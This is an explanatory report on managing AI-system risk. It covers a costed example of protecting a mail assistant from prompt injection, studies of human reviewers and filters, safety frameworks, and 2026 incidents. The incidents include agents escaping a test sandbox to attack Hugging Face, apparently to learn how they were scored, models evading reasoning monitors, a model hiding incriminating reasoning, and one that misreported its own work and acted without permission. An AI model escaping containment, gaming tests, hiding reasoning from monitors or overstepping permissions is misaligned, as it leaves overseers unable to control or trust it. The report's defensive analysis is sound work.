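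If a clerk has to approve every message and that approval stops the harm, the hidden-instructions flaw moves to the bottom row. If testers show that a draft can leak data when the clerk opens it, the first answer changes back to "yes". A company that offers a chatbot to the public would need to add a question about injury, because this tree would treat encouragement of self-harm the same as a wrong delivery date.

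## Choosing mitigations and testing what risk remains

A score or decision tree ranks a company's flaws by urgency, but the company must still decide what to do about them. The most serious flaw may have no good remedy, a minor one may be cheap to fix, and a single change may reduce several risks.

Comparing remedies can also bring in objectives that nobody considered when ranking the flaws. In one of their invented examples, Dezfuli and colleagues start with only the risk that an ageing test facility will be out of service when a space project needs it. Comparing ways to renew the facility adds four objectives: other users' near-term needs, their long-term needs, the centre's reputation and its budget. Refurbishing the facility largely deals with the risk but does little for the long-term needs or the reputation. Modernising it deals with everything except the budget. Replacing it with a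 facility of the same kind is ruled out because modernising is at least as good on every objective.

### The possible responses

For an AI system, there are eight main responses:

| Response | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the software | Removes an ordinary bug for good | Cannot remove a weakness that the model learned |
| Retrain or replace the model | Can make an attack less likely wherever the model is used | Is expensive, often depends on the supplier, and may change other behaviour |
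| Filter what goes in or out | Is cheap and quick to add | Misses some attacks and blocks some harmless messages |
| Cut permissions | Limits the damage even when an attack works | Makes the system less useful |
| Require human approval | Can stop a harm that nobody foresaw | Takes staff time, and reviewers stop paying attention |
| Monitor | Can cut short a harm that builds up slowly | Comes too late for a harm that happens at once |
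| Withdraw the feature | Removes its risks completely | Loses the benefit and brings back the risks of the old method |
| Accept the risk | Leaves money for larger risks | Leaves the harm as likely as before |

A patch will remove the mail assistant's attachment bug. Patching can only partly fix the assistant's susceptibility to hidden instructions, so the company has to rely mostly on the other responses.

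The choice is often between adding a filter and cutting permissions. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a paper on AI agents that operate a web browser, argues that filters usually lower an attack's chance of success without eliminating that type of attack, and that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking. Taken literally, that standard is too strict, since human clerks couldn't meet it either, but the argument for cutting permissions is sound. If the assistant can write only to people already in a conversation, a stranger who gets past the filter still can't make it send the conversation to a new address.

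Restricting an AI agent's permissions can make it safer but creates more work for people. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this trade-off for Claude Code, an agent from the AI developer Anthropic that writes and runs programs. Running the agent in an isolated environment (a sandbox) is safe, but someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. Asking users to approve each action needs less upkeep, but they approve 93% of requests. Anthropic therefore added an automatic filter that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

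Monitoring works best when harm takes time. Alhajjar and colleagues warn that existing tools have difficulty detecting many of the ways to exploit an AI system. Even when staff notice a leaked email, the outsider may already have read it. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes would give staff a chance to stop the email before it leaves.

### A costed example

Suppose the company plans to extend the mail assistant to all its offices and must reconsider how to protect it. The figures here are invented. Without new measures, expected annual losses are $480,000 from prompt injection, $100,000 from data extraction and $60,000 from runaway use, in which the assistant keeps making costly calls to its model until someone notices. The budget for mitigation is $160,000.

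The company can buy four measures. The security team considers a filter equally likely to remove 90% or 20% of the loss from prompt injection, an average of 55%. Human approval of every message would remove 90% of the same loss. Scanning the assistant's output for personal data would halve the loss from extraction, and a usage limit would remove 80% of the loss from runaway use.

| Measure | Cost | Expected saving | Net gain | Saving per dollar |
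|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $50,000 | $264,000 | $214,000 | $5.30 |
| Usage limit | $10,000 | $48,000 | $38,000 | $4.80 |
| Human approval | $150,000 | $432,000 | $282,000 | $2.90 |
| Output scanning | $60,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 | $0.80 |

A team that buys whatever saves most per dollar starts with the filter and then adds the usage limit. The remaining $100,000 isn't enough for human approval, and output scanning costs more than it saves, so the team stops there with a net gain of $252,000. Buying human approval and the usage limit instead would use the whole budget and have a net gain of $320,000.

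Comparing measures by savings per dollar is misleading here because the company can't buy part of a measure and the first plan leaves money unspent. Replacing the filter with human approval costs another $100,000 and saves another $168,000. The filter would still be the better purchase if the company could save more than $168,000 by spending that $100,000 elsewhere. Four measures have only 16 combinations, so the team can check them all.

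Choosing mitigations by tackling the largest losses first would also have led to the wrong choices. The best plan includes no spending on data extraction, the second-largest loss, yet the limit on runaway use, the smallest loss, is well worth buying.

The savings from two measures against the same loss cannot simply be added together. Human approval leaves $48,000 of the loss from prompt injection. Adding a filter would remove 55% of that on average, or about $26,000, which is less than the filter's price. The filter could save even less, because the two measures can fail together.

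That calculation assumes that approval works as well as expected. If it removes only half the loss, $240,000 remains, and adding the filter saves another $132,000 on average. A second layer is therefore useful partly because the first may be less effective than estimated. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends such layers for advanced AI, citing a 1961 accident in which only the last of four safety mechanisms stopped a nuclear bomb from detonating over North Carolina.

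### What a test is worth

The company could test the filter before choosing. If it learned that the filter removes 90% of the loss, it would buy the filter and the usage limit, for a net gain of $420,000. If it learned that the filter removes only 20%, it would buy human approval and the limit, for $320,000. The average of the two is $370,000, which is $50,000 more than the company can expect if it chooses now. This difference, the value of perfect information, is the most the company should pay to find out how much the filter removes.

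A real test is worth less than a perfect one because it will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose one attack in ten now works, and that blocking a given share of attacks removes the same share of the loss. A good filter would then let 1% of attacks succeed and a poor one 8%. The team tries 50 independent attacks and buys the filter if no more than one succeeds. Under this rule, the team would buy a good filter about 91% of the time and a poor one about 8% of the time. Compared with human approval, buying a good filter gains $100,000 and buying a poor one loses $236,000. If the filter is equally likely to be good or poor, the test is worth about 0.5 × 0.91 × $100,000 − 0.5 × 0.08 × $236,000, or $36,000. Trying 50 attacks should cost far less than that.

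A weaker test that was right only 70% of the time for either kind of filter would be worth nothing. The company would do best to ignore the result and buy human approval, because buying a filter that doesn't work would lose more than twice what buying one that does would gain.

Some questions are not worth investigating because their answers would not change the decision. For example, the usage limit pays for itself if it removes more than a sixth of the loss from runaway use, so the choice is the same whether it removes 70% or 80%.

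### What expected loss leaves out

The $48,000 expected annual loss that remains after human approval could come from 48 leaks a year at $1,000 each or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $48 million. As with the million-dollar leak, the company needs a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, and it should look for measures that reduce them. Restricting the assistant to one mailbox at a time might barely change the average loss, but it would make the largest possible leak much smaller.

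Expected loss also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. If the $100,000 includes only the company's own fines and lost sales, output scanning costs the company $10,000 a year more than it saves. If the people whose details leak lose another $40,000 that the company does not have to pay, scanning would save $70,000 by halving both losses, more than its $60,000 cost. The budget is already spent, so the company would have to find more money or tell its customers that they bear this risk.

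Harms also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A clerk can correct a wrong delivery date, but nobody can take back a confidential thread once an outsider has read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale that runs from zero, a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, to ten, irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. When two measures look equally good, reversibility is a reason to start with the stricter one. The company can drop human approval after three months if it proves unnecessary, but it can't reverse a leak that approval would have stopped.

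Dezfuli and colleagues show how such considerations can change a choice. In their hypothetical case, a new spacecraft engine burns unstably. Spending more on its development would reduce the risk of losing the mission to an acceptable level, with marginal risks to cost and schedule. Switching to a proven engine would also make the mission risk acceptable, but the risk to cost would be unacceptable. Because the proven engine is no better on any measure and worse on cost, the risk ratings alone would rule it out. The project's managers recommend more development, which could also benefit later missions. The directorate above them worries that development might fail and has money in reserve, so it relaxes the cost limit to allow the proven engine.

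### How well defences hold up

The costed example depends on percentages such as the filter's 90%. Published figures for AI defences vary widely from model to model and often come from tests against weak attacks.

Aydin reported that identical defences had effects ranging from a 96% reduction in successful attacks to a 135% increase, but this range combines results for two flaws. The reduction was for emotional framing and the increase was for false claims about sources. For false claims alone, telling the model to verify information had no measurable benefit on some models and increased successful attacks on others.

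The defence's effects in these laboratory trials also varied by flaw. For the median model, it stopped identity confusion entirely, reduced overload with irrelevant text by 67%, and reduced four other flaws by between 0% and 8%. However, it made attacks using false claims about sources 32% more successful. Against this flaw, Aydin advises against generic instructions to verify and prefers to protect the documents a model retrieves. For the mail assistant, that would mean restricting who can add files to the shared folder.

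Defences also tend to look better against old attacks than against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When attackers adapted to the defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

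Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A filter that fails their test may still stop most of the crude attacks a small company receives. In the costed example, the filter could remove 90% of the loss from careless attackers and 20% from determined ones.

Newer results look much better, but they come from an easier test. In an evaluation paid for by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models protected by Anthropic's filter, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model and not against these defences, so the result doesn't contradict the finding on adaptive attackers. It also shows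 little about the filter, because only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. If independent tests confirm the difference between the two companies' models, the choice of model may matter more than the choice of filter.

Artificial test cases can also be easier than real ones. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's filter missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The two sets contain different kinds of action, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The filter also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a filter with these error rates would block nearly 50 harmless actions for each dangerous one it stopped.

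Anthropic argued that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what users would otherwise do. A safeguard with that rate is a clear improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every action.

### How reliably people catch errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. In the costed example, human approval is the best choice because we assume it removes 90% of the loss from prompt injection. It has to remove at least 76% to beat the filter. Recent experiments with programming agents suggest that reviewers often do much worse than that.

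In the largest test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands. With a refusal rate of 13.6%, human approval in the costed example would cost $150,000 and save about $65,000.

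Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the filter the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, which probably made them less careful. But the experiment shows how little a tired reviewer may add to a filter, since people stopped only six of the 116 commands that the filter missed.

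Mistakes are harder to catch when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to build small functions with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the standard checks did not reveal. Participants had been told that the checks were incomplete, but they found and corrected only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they were confident that the code met all the requirements.

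After seeing how their first solutions had performed, the participants corrected 51% of the hidden defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. An obvious failure seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Time spent was a clearer sign of good review. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

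A better display may not make people much more accurate at checking an AI agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for people checking a web-browsing agent. It helped the 12 participants find errors faster, but it made no meaningful difference to how accurately they judged the agent's answers, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study could have been too small to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

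*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. None of these experiments involved clerks reading mail, and deciding whether a thread may go to a certain address is easier than finding a subtle error in a program. The company's own earlier test is more relevant: the clerk caught 34 of 40 planted leaks, or 85%. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%, so the test doesn't show that approval reaches the 76% it needs. The clerk may also have become more watchful after finding the first few leaks. A better test would hide occasional leaks among hundreds of ordinary drafts, including some late in the day.

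The company can also make the reviewer's job easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes, and considers it impossible to approve every action an agent takes during a long task. The mail assistant could send routine acknowledgements without asking, and check with the clerk only about messages with attachments, new recipients or confidential threads. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. The difference may be partly because plans are more often wrong, but it fits the idea that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

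Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of about 960 reviews per 10,000 messages.

### Testing again after a change

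Once a measure is in place, the team should test the system again with attacks the measure's builders have never seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for Anthropic's filter. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the filter, and Apollo then tested it on a second set it had withheld. In that second set, the filter caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

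Each attack should be tested alongside a harmless example that closely matches it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that without these matched controls, testers can't tell whether a filter recognises the attack or some other difference between the test pages. If every malicious email in the test has white text in the signature, the team should include harmless emails that also have white text there but contain no instructions. A filter that blocks both has learned to detect white text, and an attacker can avoid it by using black text.

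The upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the success rate after *n* attempts without a success applies here too. If attacks worked 10% of the time before the mitigation and 50 new attempts all fail, the mitigation may still have removed as little as 40% of successful attacks. To claim that it removed 90%, the team needs about 300 independent attempts that all fail.

The retest should also check for faults that the mitigation itself causes. A filter may block customers' complaints because they contain phrases such as "ignore my last message". Human approval may delay urgent replies, and a usage limit may stop the assistant halfway through answering a customer. The company should measure how these faults affect its objectives for speed and staff time, as well as security.

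Updates to the model are another reason to test. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), attacks on an agent that was using Amazon's website succeeded 4% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 32% with the newer Sonnet 3.7. Those models are now old, but the result shows that an upgrade can unintentionally weaken a protection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most companies cannot afford comprehensive tests of agents that take many steps. A small set of tests for each known flaw, repeated whenever the model or its permissions change, is more realistic.

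The team then records the risk that remains. For the hidden instructions, an invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measures in place | A clerk approves every message |
| Version | Assistant 2.4 with the supplier's October model |
| Test | 300 new attacks with different wordings, mixed with ordinary mail over three weeks |
| Result | The assistant obeyed 27 of them, and the clerk stopped 25 of the 27 drafts |
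| Remaining loss | About $36,000 a year if the clerk stops 93%; about $110,000 if the clerk stops 77% |
| New faults | 3% of replies missed the one-day deadline |
| Not tested | Messages from hijacked customer accounts |
| Test again | After a new model, a new permission or a real attack, and in any case within six months |

The estimate of the remaining loss needs both figures because 25 successes in 27 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 98%. It also needs the line for what the team didn't test, because neither figure includes hijacked accounts.

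## Deciding whether to release, restrict or stop an AI system

After the retest, the company knows roughly how much harm the hidden instructions could still do with a clerk approving every message. Other records describe other flaws. A manager might reasonably accept each flaw on its own, but the head of operations has to consider them all together when deciding whether to release, restrict or stop the assistant.

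### Adding up the residual risks

The company's limit is a 1% chance per month that a confidential thread leaks. When it knew of four ways this could happen, it gave each a limit of 0.25%. Suppose testers keep finding flaws that each add a 0.2% chance, and a manager accepts each because 0.2% is below 0.25%. If the flaws cause leaks independently, the chance of at least one leak in a month is 1 − 0.998ⁿ:

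| Accepted flaws | Chance of a leak in a month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200% |
| 5 | 0.996% |
| 6 | 1.194% |
| 9 | 1.786% |

The sixth flaw takes the assistant's total risk over the limit, although it is no worse than the first. Someone who reviews one record at a time won't notice this, so each acceptance should state the new total.

Adding the probabilities is quicker, and gives 1.2% for six flaws. If the list includes the leaks that need two flaws together, the sum is never too low, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances, however they are related. But the true total may be much lower. For example, if nine flaws all depend on the same hijacked account and succeed or fail together, the total is still 0.2%.

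The estimates may also share an error. If all nine are based on the clerk missing one leak in 20, but the clerk misses one in 10, every figure doubles and the total becomes 3.5%. The team should therefore find the assumption that most of its records rely on and recalculate the total without it.

A total also allows trades that the company may not want, such as a fix for many small leaks offsetting a new flaw that exposes every mailbox. The company can rule this out by refusing, whatever the total, to release the assistant while a stranger can obtain every mailbox without anyone in the company acting. This fixed threshold is much like the non-numerical tests in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174. The threshold alone isn't enough, since all nine small flaws would pass it.

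### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. For the mail assistant, the main claim might be that the chance of a leak stays below 1% a month in the company's own offices. One supporting claim is that the clerk stops most bad drafts, and the 300-attack test is evidence for it. Another is that hijacked customer accounts add little risk, but the company has no evidence for that. A total risk estimate could hide this gap because it may leave out untested risks.

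Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents a much larger argument in this form. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient.

Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence, each of which leads only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion. If the four lines were independent, and each were five times as probable for a sound model as for a misaligned one, together they would favour the sound model by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test,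 several lines of evidence could be misleading at once, and the four together might be little stronger than one.

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they may assume it is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the dangers that mattered because they assumed the aircraft was safe. A company can reduce the risk of a similar mistake by paying someone to argue against release.

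### What current rules ask of the decision-maker

A company that buys an AI assistant will mostly encounter NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind. Developers of the most capable models can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Two of these developers have well-known policies of their own, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026).

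| | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Whether outsiders can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Any decision to continue developing or using a system | Ranked risks, the response to each, and what remains | The organisation | No formal route |
| EU Code | A general-purpose model that could cause large-scale harm | A report explaining why the risk is acceptable | The developer | Yes, the European Commission can intervene |
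| OpenAI | A model that reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | No formal route |
| Anthropic | A regular schedule, with extra updates for individual models | A Risk Report on its models | Anthropic | Outside reviewers can comment on some reports |

In the Manage function of NIST's framework, an organisation first decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It then chooses to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each important risk. It tells buyers and users about the residual risk, which NIST defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks. It also makes someone responsible for switching the system off if it does not behave as intended. NIST sets no limit on residual risk, so two organisations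 could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

There is little evidence that such frameworks improve decisions. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, compared 16 of them, including a draft of NIST's, and considered it unclear how well they work. They may still help organisations notice missing steps. For example, Ee and colleagues compared the safety commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 with the functions in NIST's framework, and found that the companies had not committed to a pre-release review based on the results of their risk assessments.

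Under the EU Code, developers define their own tiers of risk and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. They must also describe, in their report to the Commission's AI Office, the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The mail company could easily copy this requirement, and its condition might be that hijacked accounts send more than one malicious message in 20. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Firms that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office.

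Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could open new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

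OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets EU and Californian rules. It may define catastrophic risk differently from OpenAI's own safety framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI no longer treated as a critical risk in its safety framework, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

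In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, gained two powers: it can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but Anthropic still decides whether to release, restrict or stop a system.

### Capability thresholds and estimates of risk

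OpenAI's High and Critical levels are capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. A risk estimate also includes who would misuse the model, how often they would try, and how well the safeguards would stop them.

The case for capability thresholds is that developers can test a model before release without guessing at attackers' plans. Such guesses can be very uncertain. In Murray and colleagues' estimate of ransomware attempts, the top of the range was about 60 times the bottom. A developer that wanted to release a model could justify it by using the low end of such a range. Changing the result of a capability test is harder, at least when the test is public.

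A capability threshold is not based on how many people will use a model, since the model has the same capabilities whether its developer gives it to 200 vetted testers or to 100 million strangers. Tests can also stop being informative. Anthropic reported in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

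Developers can use a risk estimate to set the threshold. Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a severe attack that uses its model, expects 50 groups to try each year, and has safeguards that stop 99% of them. A group that gets past the safeguards can then have at most a 0.2% chance of success (50 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.001). If tests suggest that the model would raise that chance to 2%, the model is over the threshold, and the developer can't release it until the safeguards stop 99.9% of groups. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be rough. But unlike a label such as "High", the calculation gives a reason for the threshold and shows which safeguard claim the release depends on.

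### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

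OpenAI had known that its models were good at hacking but had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with an expanded monitor. In the replay, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, although OpenAI built the expanded monitor after learning what had happened.

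#### The pause and the restart

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

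The developer acted before it knew that Astra had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, since a pause is easier to reverse than a break-in. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

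OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Its posts describe the kinds of control it required, such as stronger isolation, but don't give the thresholds for meeting them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the run met a standard set beforehand or one that OpenAI adjusted to fit what it had achieved.

#### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September the evidence on capability was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of this skill. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra clearly beat the previous model on that test too. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level,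 and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

Astra's safeguard results were also better than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of test attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. If a developer needed to stop 99.9% of attackers, as in the invented calculation, its other safeguards would have to stop nearly 99% of those the model let through. The test requests were probably harder to refuse than typical ones, but a determined attacker would also choose hard ones and could keep trying. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't report the number of trials for either result.

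OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get access within days. A longer-lasting restriction applied to advanced hacking work, which OpenAI at first reserved for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's acknowledgement that the limits would also block some legitimate work by defenders.

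OpenAI also knew of a weakness in its second line of defence, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, states that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which the model had been told to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in ordinary tests.

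That reply is only partly reassuring. The monitor matters most when the model is misbehaving, and a misbehaving model may also hide its reasoning. The two safeguards could therefore fail together, like the mail assistant's filter and clerk. The decision required a figure for how often the monitor misses misbehaviour that Astra initiates itself. The overview does not give one, and it may be impossible to measure if Astra rarely initiates misbehaviour.

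#### The second pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's isolation failed again on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the network restrictions. This time, the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

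At the end of the month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

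The stated reasons concern the model's behaviour, not a new level of capability. OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, which is a practical test because it needs no estimate of absolute risk. But a model can be no worse than its predecessor and still be too dangerous. The decision was easier than the ones in August because, at least by Altman's account, safety and commercial interest favoured the same choice.

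OpenAI did not hold back the whole generation. Its *Safety* news page shows that by November it had introduced GPT-6.1 Sol and published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra. That month it also described a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

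OpenAI is also introducing safety cases for training. It calls them an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but no replacement for the 2025 version seems to have appeared by December.

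### Developers who set their own limits

The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but objects that the Critical level is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Nobody outside the company can say how this threshold compares with another developer's. A developer can also change its own threshold, and has the most reason to do so when a competitor is ahead.

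Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy is the main example. Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced this approach with published safety goals and Risk Reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

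*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes an earlier, similar exception that lets OpenAI change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

One reply is that nobody should have read these policies as binding promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending Anthropic's change, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is accurate, but it largely supports the critics' point that the earlier commitment offered little protection.

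A stronger reply is that a developer that pauses alone may not make anyone safer. If its competitors continue with weaker safeguards, they will develop the same dangerous capability anyway, and the most careful company will have less influence over how people use it. This depends on how far behind the competitors are and whether they would follow its example. OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a leading company can withstand a short stop, but not how much it would lose by pausing for six months.

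In April, Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. This removes a misunderstanding, but it doesn't give outsiders a commitment they can hold the company to. The new Risk Reports make the company more accountable because outsiders can check its reasoning, even if they can't predict its decision.

Some revisions are improvements. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research, which referred to doubling the rate of progress, because readers could not tell whether this meant the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. That kind of change corrects a measurement, whereas a change made because a competitor is ahead means the company accepts more danger than before, although the danger itself has not changed. A developer could show the difference by reporting, for a year after any change, what it would have decided under the old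 limit. The mail company could do the same if it relaxed its 1% limit on leaks.

Developers have since asked for limits that apply to all of them. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability thresholds that no developer should pass without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would give priority to how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation and wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

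Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Its members would still set their own limits, but one company could no longer change a limit without the others noticing. Of the four sets of rules now in force, only the EU's gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

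## Checking whether the process works and how it fails

Suppose the mail company has run its assistant for six months with a clerk approving every message, and nobody has reported a leak. The head of operations can conclude very little from this. Even if the true chance of a leak were 2% a month, twice her limit, the company would have an 89% chance of going six months without one (0.98⁶). She needs measures that can reveal problems before a leak happens.

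### What to track

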